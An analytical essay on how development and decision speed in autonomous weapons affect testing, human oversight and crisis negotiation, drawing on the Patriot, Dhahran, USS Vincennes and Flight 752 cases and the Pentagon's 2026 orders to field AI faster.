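# Speed in Autonomous Weapons: What Haste Does to Safeguards and to Time for Negotiation

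## Two kinds of speed, and what each may cost

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Navies and armies have had simple ones since the 1980s, mostly guns and missiles that shoot down other missiles, and several countries are now developing far more capable ones. Their armed forces want two kinds of speed. Development tempo is how quickly a weapon moves from idea through testing to use, and how often its makers change it afterwards. Decision tempo is how quickly a force goes from detecting something to acting on it. Either can be fast while the other is slow. For example, a navy could spend twenty years developing a gun that fires two seconds after a radar contact.

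Critics argue that a force that develops weapons in a hurry tests them less, so the weapons reach the field with undiscovered faults and fail in ways their operators did not expect. They also argue that a force that makes decisions faster checks less before it fires and leaves its government less time to talk to the other side, so that a war starts or widens without anyone having chosen it. Each argument depends on a series of causal steps, any of which might not hold. For example, an army might save time on paperwork and still test properly, and a fast machine might leave people more time to think.

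### How an autonomous weapon works

An autonomous weapon engages a target in four steps. It senses its surroundings with a camera, radar or other sensor, and software classifies what it detects. The software then decides whether to attack, usually by applying rules people set beforehand, and if it decides to, the weapon attacks. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on these weapons, gives an example in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A soldier launches a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area and then dives onto its target. Its software, trained on images of Russian tanks, checks each new image for a match. The drone flies on unless it finds one, in which case it attacks and nobody can call it back.

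People can have different roles in that sequence. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, sets out the usual terms. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine carries on unless the person supervising it steps in. With a human out of the loop, a person chooses to launch the weapon, but nobody can intervene until it has finished. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions, which a person then approves.

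The definition of an autonomous weapon given above follows Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. But Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that no one can agree on what the term means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, would extend the definition to software that selects targets and directs other weapons to them.

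The person's place in the process determines how long a fault can continue before somebody corrects it. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had software that mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the HARM would have few wrong targets in view, and its operator could decide not to fire the next missile. The Harpy would have far more chances to find a wrong target, and its crew might be unable to recall any Harpies already in the air. A reusable drone with the same fault could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

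Human soldiers make mistakes too, and perhaps more of them. But Scharre points out that thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way at once, whereas a thousand copies of one program could.

### Why software fails outside its tests

Testing and evaluation means checking, before and after a weapon is fielded, that it works as intended in realistic conditions. Robustness is a weapon's ability to keep working acceptably in conditions it wasn't designed or tested for, including under enemy interference. Testing can never cover every combination of conditions, because there are too many. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions give more than a million combinations, and forty give more than a trillion.

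Scharre's best example involves the F-22 fighter, which is not an autonomous weapon. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22s crossed the international date line and their onboard computers shut down. Everyone involved knew the date line existed, but the tests had not caught what the software would do on reaching it. Software that learns from data can also fail in stranger ways. In one study that Scharre cites, image classifiers that were generally about as good as people at recognising objects identified patterns resembling television static as animals and other things, with more than 99.6% confidence. In war, the enemy looks for inputs that cause such errors.

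Testing still removes most software faults. According to Scharre, typical industrial software contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing has in some cases cut that to between 0.1 and 0.5, roughly a hundredfold improvement. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines of code, so even at the lower rate it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would presumably be harmless, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones are not. The first claim therefore has a sound basis, since a force that skips testing keeps the faults that testing would have removed. These figures don't show whether hurried forces actually skip it.

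### The case for speed

Some attacks happen too fast for a person to respond. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes automatic defences on armoured vehicles that can detect, track and intercept a rocket-propelled grenade before the crew is aware of it. Ships face a related problem in a saturation attack, when more missiles arrive at once, from different directions, than the crew can handle. Horowitz told Schneider that the operator of a Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, can then switch on an algorithm that targets and hits the missiles automatically. Waiting for a person's approval may mean losing the ship, and few critics of autonomous weapons object to this use. By Horowitz's count, about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

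The second argument concerns jamming. Most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator, which CSIS calls their tether, and a drone that loses it drifts off course or falls. Software that can finish the attack without the operator removes this weakness. Strictly, this is a reason for autonomy rather than speed, although Burgess Laird notes in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that links to distant command centres also cause delays.

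The more ambitious argument concerns whole battles. Military planners often describe combat as a cycle, called the OODA loop, in which each side observes, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. A side that completes the cycle faster changes the situation before its opponent has responded to the last change, so the opponent keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. Laird reports that US planners expect swarms of autonomous weapons to do this, coordinating their movements at machine speed and overwhelming an enemy that lacks them.

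This easily leads to a fear of falling behind. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made faster decisions, even if they were bad ones. Senior officials disagreed about the answer. Scharre (2018) quotes Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, warning that others would be less constrained and that holding back would put the country at "a fundamental disadvantage". The same briefing quotes General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who a year later wanted to keep people in the decision to take lethal action.

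Advocates of faster development argue that technology now changes more quickly than armed forces buy it. The United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to deal with that lag, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. In December the Pentagon was still setting deadlines to establish it, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Bondar and Mande write, "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," and argue that Russia already fields fully autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learns from every engagement. But they recommend that US forces start experimenting now in their own exercises, which amounts to testing earlier, so people worried about skipped tests need not oppose it.

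### The case for caution

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, accepts much of the case for speed. But he worries that fear of an arms race can do damage during development even where there is no race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that AI research and development took up about 0.7% of the US defense budget in 2020, which he considers far too little to count as an arms race. Militaries that believe they are in one may still cut corners on testing, which he calls a "race to the bottom" on safety.

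His evidence comes from the V-22 Osprey, an older, crewed aircraft with tilting rotors that crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Government investigators found that schedule pressure had led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard then caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The Osprey is a documented case of the whole first chain, from deadline to deaths, but it was not autonomous, so it is not evidence of how software behaves. A programme can also be slow overall and still rush the part that matters for safety. The F-35 took 25 years to get from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

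Horowitz (2026) is less worried about this. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he argues that militaries want their weapons to work, that an unsafe weapon by definition does not work well, and that difficulty in validating AI has been a key obstacle to its adoption by American forces. Scharre agrees that the incentive exists but doubts that it always prevails, because an organisation under pressure can misjudge its own risks, as NASA did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. The disagreement is about whether a deadline set at the top puts pressure on the people who run the tests. That is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs from one programme to the next.

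Scharre describes an "arms race in speed" over decision tempo, in which one side automates to react faster, the other automates to keep up, and both end with less control and no lasting advantage. In an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, he raised the possibility of a flash war, in which automated systems start or widen a conflict by reacting to each other before people can step in. He expects any such shift in warfare to take decades.

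Keeping a person in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Horowitz expects this bias to be worst when a technology is new and people overrate it. Speed aggravates it because people in a hurry rely on quick, intuitive judgments. He is most concerned about senior leaders using decision-support systems, and much less about drone swarms. He told Schneider that operators in the field have training and procedures to guard against over-trusting a machine, but that these do not necessarily apply to senior leaders.

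Laird argues that once fighting moves faster than political leaders can decide, they lose the time to exchange signals and look for a diplomatic way out. Machines may also misread those signals. If one side eases its attacks to invite talks, weapons programmed to exploit every opening might press forward during the lull. He also describes a future war in the Baltic in which NATO swarms attack Russian air defences in Kaliningrad. NATO means only to push back an invasion, but Russia relies on some of the radars and command posts under attack to protect its nuclear forces, and may conclude that those forces are the real target. This would be inadvertent escalation, a conflict growing through acts that were not meant, or not expected, to widen it. NATO's choice of targets causes the misunderstanding, and speed leaves less time to clear it up.

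Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* is the best-known treatment of the subject, and it is cautious. It examines how two features of autonomous weapons, faster operations and reduced human control, could affect arms races, deterrence and crises. Much depends on crisis stability, a situation in which neither side gains enough from striking first to be tempted to do so. According to Grauer's summary in *Article Review 137* (2020), fast weapons could make a first strike more attractive, but a government might also hold back because it doubts its own weapons and cannot know how the enemy's are programmed to respond. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, are much more certain that the weapons will bring an arms race and unstable crises. Horowitz's caution seems the better guide for now. Writing about nuclear forces in 2026, he still found too little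 evidence to support even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on stability.

### Fast decisions and slow armies

Machines speed up decisions, but missiles, ships and armies still have to cover the distance, although both camps sometimes talk as if war as a whole will speed up. Suppose a crew spends two minutes approving a HARM shot and the missile then flies for four and a half minutes. Replacing the crew with software that needs two seconds would cut the total from six and a half minutes to a little over four and a half. The same saving would go unnoticed in an armoured brigade that needs three days to reach the front. Horowitz makes a similar point about mobile nuclear missile launchers. Software may locate one at a given moment, but the launcher will have moved by the time a strike arrives. Cyberattacks are the main exception, since they have no distance to cover.

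The time a side under attack has for judgment is roughly the time until impact minus the time it needs to detect and identify the attack and to carry out a response. Faster missiles shorten the time until impact. Faster machines can shorten detection, identification and response, which leaves more time for thinking. Horowitz counts this extra time as a real benefit of automated early warning, provided the algorithm works. But the force could just as easily use those minutes to fire sooner, in which case leaders would not get them.

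Past events and current wars offer ways to check each link. The crews of Patriot batteries in 2003 and of the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988 had very little time to question their systems' output, so these cases test human supervision under pressure. The Pentagon's 2026 orders to field AI faster can help show whether deadlines reduce testing, while Ukraine's drones, which their makers revise within weeks, may show that quick correction can make up for rushed development. The 2026 Iran war raises the question of whether a person's approval remains a real check when software supplies the targets. Stock markets have already let algorithms react to each other at full speed, which led to the 2010 Flash Crash and the losses at Knight Capital. The false alarm of 1983 and the defence of Israel in 2024 may show whether machines can give leaders more time. The July 1914 crisis and the Cuban missile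 crisis involved no autonomous weapons, so they can test the link between time and settlement separately. Researchers can also use war games to run the same crisis again with a different deadline.

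## Air-defence crews with minutes to decide: Patriot and USS Vincennes

Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system, in service since 1984, that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop.

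During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired on nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. British and American investigators later reconstructed what happened.

### The friendly-fire incidents of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw a symbol on their radar screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was heading straight for them. Their equipment sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired and shot down the Tornado, killing the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

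Several safeguards had failed before that minute began. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by how they flew, and its criteria were loose enough to cover the many types in use worldwide. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the types Iraq had. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the sky.

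Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, since the board concluded that the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would then probably have reclassified it. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on teaching them to recognise false alarms. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a separate American investigation found no negligence and that nobody faced charges or discipline.

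Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it, causing no casualties.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains how the third incident happened. After the Tornado incident, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any shot, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. About ten days after the first shooting, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that they should prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile with its own seeker, found a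 US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Commanders introduced the standby procedure as a safeguard in the middle of a war, so they can't have had much time to test it. It relied on an officer remembering which mode the batteries were in. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews in both shootings had done what the Army trained them to do.

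The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Eight of the nine interceptions worked, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused any damage. But the board thought the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, whereas in Iraq those nine missiles flew among about 41,000 coalition sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Even if Patriot misread only one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false.

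### How far haste explains the failure

The Army knew about the main faults beforehand. IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) quotes Scharre, who points out that the Army neither corrected this nor covered it in training.

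Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in particular. Its logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the risk of hitting the wrong thing mattered much less. Early studies he took part in indicated that this logic was too unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations to use against aircraft. When Patriot entered service, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriots then fired automatically at Iraqi Scud missiles and seemed to do well.

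After that war the Army came to rely on the automatic mode and cut its crews' training and experience. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 setting out the dangers, to no effect. When he gave it to the investigators after 2003, one of them told him it had predicted everything that happened.

Hurried development can't be the main explanation, because the Army had eleven years to act on that paper. Ding blames a slow development method called the waterfall. The military fixes the requirements at the start, and the contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Soldiers try it near the end, when changing the design is expensive. Hawley told an interviewer that an insect landing on an early Patriot control panel could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

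Deadlines do damage even in a slow programme. Hawley writes that programme offices care mostly about schedule and budget, which rarely leave time to redesign or retest anything. Ding cites government auditors who found that the Army had pressed ahead with producing an earlier version of Patriot although tests had identified major problems. This partly supports the first claim, because schedule pressure weakened the response to test results, but the tests had still been done and had found the faults.

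Ding proposes developing software in short cycles with constant feedback from users. His example is Kessel Run, an Air Force software team whose flight-planning tool began to fail under the load of the 2021 Kabul evacuation. Within 12 hours the team had consulted users, tried its changes in a test environment and installed several fixes. Ding accepts that this was a single mission and that the same approach may not suit nuclear command systems. His theory also doesn't account for the Tornado's faulty IFF. But the example is a good reason not to assume that slower development is safer.

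### Dhahran, 1991: a correction that arrived a day late

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery assigned to protect the nearby air base did not fire at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, and it could store numbers to a precision of only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact binary form, much as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost about 0.0000000954 seconds per tick. There are 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours:

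3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

That sounds harmless, but a Scud is very fast. The computer told the radar to look for it only within a small area of sky, the range gate. The gate moved off target by the clock error multiplied by the missile's speed, which GAO's figures imply was about 2,000 metres per second:

0.3433 × 2,000 ≈ 687 metres

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
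|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After a Patriot battery had been running for about 20 hours, an incoming Scud would fall outside the range gate, the area where the radar looked for it, and Patriot would lose it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The Army already knew something was wrong, because on 11 February it had received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. It released corrected software within five days, on 16 February. On 21 February it warned Patriot users about "very long run times" but did not say how long, because officials assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to matter. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, a delay Army officials blamed on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. Restarting the system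 would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, so clear advice to restart every few hours would have been enough.

This is a strong case for correcting weapons quickly, although nobody can be sure that a working Patriot would have stopped the Scud. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the evidence did not support the project manager's claim that Patriot succeeded against 70% of Scuds.

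The Army also ran no endurance test on Patriot until after the war. It had designed the system to defend against aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, moving often and running for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War, Patriot stayed put, ran for days and faced Scuds for the first time, and the Army changed its software six times. The postwar test was meant to find other problems caused by long running, and a similar test before the war might have revealed the clock error.

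### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off on a routine flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and can guide missiles to them. Its data tapes survived, so investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the computer's record with the crew's memories. The following timeline, with distances in nautical miles, comes from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988).

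| Time (GMT) | The airliner, as Aegis recorded it | On board the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, sending a civilian IFF code | One operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy". Another checks the airline timetable, but the flight is 27 minutes late. |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | At about this time its track number in the system changes from 4474 to 4131. |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The crew radio a first warning on a military frequency. |
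| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports an IFF code that Iranian F-14 fighters use. Warnings begin on the civilian distress frequency. One of the ship's guns jams. |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its commander that it will fire at 20 miles, and he agrees but wants warnings first. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises his hand in acknowledgement. |
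| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain decides not to fire yet. The warnings continue without a reply. |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Towards the end of this minute an operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending. |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, still climbing | The captain turns the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet. |

The computer recorded the correct altitude throughout and never recorded a military code from the airliner. But the crew reported afterwards that they had shot down an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. The airliner was in fact climbing through more than 12,000 feet at about 380 knots.

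The F-14 report probably began with a device one operator used to query aircraft. He had set it to listen for replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, and it did not follow the airliner automatically as it flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Once the crew believed they were facing a fighter, other information seemed to confirm it. Intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the aircraft was flying towards the ship and ignoring warnings.

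Navy medical experts suggested that the operator who reported the descent had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress rejects information that contradicts what he expects. The captain's chief adviser on air defence could have caught the mistake by glancing at the altitude on his own console. He told investigators that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. Relying on colleagues rather than the machine is almost the opposite of automation bias.

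The design of Aegis made the mistake easier. Its large screens did not display altitude, and its consoles showed only the current altitude, so an operator had to compare readings over time to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Ding reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, argued in the 1970s for an indicator of changing altitude but lost the argument. After the shooting, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy consider adding one.

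Ding also describes a later reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, based on the change of track number. Aegis may have given the airliner's old number, 4474, to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have received details of an aircraft that really was descending. The official timeline is consistent with this. At 06:52 one operator briefly called up 4474 and got an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew later reported for the airliner. If Dotterway is right, Aegis had accurate data on both aircraft but changed their track numbers without alerting the crew.

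Haste may have played a small part. The Navy sent the Vincennes to the Gulf at five days' notice, and the crew missed two of the exercises that ships normally completed first. Fogarty's team still found the crew's training satisfactory, and they had practised similar situations on the way. The tests of Aegis itself look like a bigger weakness. Ding cites a report, published three weeks after the shooting, in which auditors said that test targets always came from a predictable area and that crews could often work out when to expect them. Such tests can't show how people will cope with an unidentified aircraft in the middle of a gun battle.

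The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. But the short time doesn't fully explain his decision. The captain of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, watched the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat. He noted that it was sending out no radar signals and that F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Two of his crew identified it as a civilian flight. His task was easier, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not fighting gunboats.

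### Flight 752 and the F-15s over Kuwait

Iranian air defenders made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020, when they shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and it expected retaliation. According to Iranian investigators, the crew had moved their launcher without realigning it, so the airliner seemed to be coming from a different direction. The crew could not reach their commanders and fired without permission.

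*Meaning-less Human Control* discusses the shooting alongside the Vincennes and Patriot cases, which were similar. The crew expected an attack, as the sailors on the Vincennes had, and lacked a proper link to anyone who could see the wider picture, as had the Patriot battery that hit the Tornado. Iran's rule requiring permission could have given the crew time for a check, but it depended on a connection that failed.

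The loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, at first looked like another case of this kind. The American command in the region, CENTCOM, attributed it to Kuwaiti air defences in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. Jennings (2026) noted in *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti ‘friendly fire', crews eject* that the early official accounts did not identify the unit responsible. Many observers suspected a Patriot.

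But the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), which drew a lesson about AI within days of the incident. CENTCOM opened an investigation into the cause. If the newspaper's sources were right, a pilot shot down the three jets, and the incident is poor evidence about automated air defence.

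### More time or more automation

Giving people more time when they face short deadlines helps only if better information arrives or somebody checks the information they already have. More time would probably have saved the Tornado, because new information was about to correct the computer. The captain of the Vincennes had permission to fire at 20 miles and waited until Flight 655 was about 10 miles away, which gained him roughly a minute and a half but did not save the aircraft. False reports that it was descending reached him near the end of that period, 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

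Crews defending against ballistic missiles often cannot take more time to decide. Hawley considers these engagements too fast and complex for a person to control directly. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since permission would often have come too late. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the delay harmed no one.

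The opposite response is to automate more, on the grounds that the failures are human. The Vincennes is better evidence for automating the checks, for example with a display that showed everyone the aircraft was climbing, than for automating the decision to fire. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. But Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, and Crowe pointed out that without the F-14 report the airliner would still have counted as "unidentified assumed hostile". He thought the captain would have had to treat it the same way, so a machine that followed the same rules might well have fired too. In 2003, Patriot's own classification was the first mistake in both fatal incidents.

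The right amount of automation therefore depends on what else is in the sky. Hawley supports a high level of automation against a saturation attack by ballistic missiles. Successful interceptions can also make it easier for a government to hold back, as happened with the defence of Israel in 2024. But a setting that works against a missile barrage is dangerous in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Patriot's automatic mode made this worse because it was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence a decision.

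Supervising such a system is hard because people are bad at staying alert when nothing happens, and when something does, they first have to work out what the machine has been doing. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley therefore argues that automation often requires more training, and that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its rules require. He wants crews to learn from hard cases when to trust the machine and when to question it, which drills with a known right answer do not teach.

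The Army took some of this advice. It added oversight of decisions to fire and began using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that soldiers moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. When tests of new Patriot software departed from the script, crews still made the same kinds of mistake.

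## The Pentagon's 2026 orders to field AI faster

The Army sent Patriot to war in 2003 although it had found in tests that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, makes that harder to repeat because it requires senior officials to check the test results of many new autonomous weapons before troops receive them. But in 2026 President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Defense Department, which they call the Department of War, to adopt AI much faster. The department that runs the safeguards must now also meet these deadlines, so the orders are a good test of the claim that hurried development weakens testing.

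### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive bans no particular weapon, as Horowitz told reporters when the revised version came out, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Nor does it require a human in the loop. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that judgment can consist of deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's formal title, a new autonomous weapon normally goes through these steps:

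1. **Design.** Engineers build the weapon to finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Its controls must show clearly what it is doing and how to switch its functions on and off.
2. **First review.** Before formal development begins, three senior officials must approve the weapon: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review.
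3. **Testing.** Testers try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts and uses countermeasures. They also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
4. **Second review.** Before fielding, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. They check the test results, the operators' training and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.
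5. **Changes after fielding.** Testers check that new software has not damaged critical safety features. If the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change so much that the weapon no longer matches what the officials approved, it needs both reviews again.

The ability to end an engagement can be built into the weapon itself. Nobody can recall the loitering munition in Horowitz's tank-hunting example, but it could still satisfy this rule if it ended the engagement automatically after a set time or at the edge of a set area.

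Many weapons are exempt from the two reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or saturation attacks are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. Phalanx fits this description, and Patriot's automatic mode probably does when its targets are missiles. Exempt weapons must still undergo realistic testing.

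A weapon's category depends partly on its intended use. Tan points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because of doctrine and policy alone. The directive forbids commanders to use such a weapon autonomously without approval, but the hardware may not prevent them from doing so. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber weapons and software that is not part of a weapon. The latter probably includes many decision-support systems, such as those that helped American forces choose targets in the 2026 Iran war.

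The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover testing, but senior officials use the second review to confirm that the tests were good enough, so waiving it removes people who might notice a gap in the testing.

### The memo of 9 January 2026

The Department of War (2026) set out its new AI strategy in a six-page memo from Hegseth. Much of it concerns ordinary software. One of its seven "Pace-Setting Projects", GenAI.mil, gives commercial AI models to the department's three million staff, and another uses AI agents to speed up office work. Other projects are much closer to weapons. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, up to "kill chain execution", carrying out the steps from finding a target to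 attacking it. Hegseth gave each project six months to hold a first demonstration with its intended users.

He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The memo doesn't define alignment. AI researchers use the word for whether a system pursues what its makers intend, while a Pentagon official might mean agreement between offices. The first meaning seems likelier in an AI strategy, but Hegseth offers no evidence for the comparison under either one. The comparison also can't hold equally for every system. A model that sometimes misunderstands instructions may do little harm drafting letters but a great deal selecting targets. The directive addresses this by requiring testing to a standard that matches the harm an unintended engagement could do.

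Hegseth ordered the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how quickly each project deploys its systems and completes its operational cycles, and to report the results every month. The office must also rank a wider group of AI projects by "speed and impact". Teams whose speed is compared every month have a reason to skip slow tests. Hegseth also ordered measures of how much people use each system and how it affects missions, which might reveal some failures, but he set no measure of how thoroughly each system had been tested.

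The same office must arrange for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. This is ambitious but hardly alarming for office software, and it would be much harder to do safely in a weapon. If an autonomous drone relied on such a model to recognise targets, a new model could behave differently enough to require both senior reviews again, with realistic tests in between, and it is hard to see how all that could fit into a month. The memo does not make clear whether the 30-day rule would apply in such a case.

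Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth says he wants to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, security authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". This could mean removing whatever delays testing, such as a shortage of test ranges, and that would help safety. It could also mean that he regards testing itself as one of the policies that inhibit fielding. The phrase "other policies" makes the second reading more likely, but an official who wanted to protect testing could cite the first.

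The memo creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Congress requires some operational and live-fire testing by law, so the board cannot waive it. Directive 3000.09 is only department policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it. The memo never mentions the directive, which remained in force.

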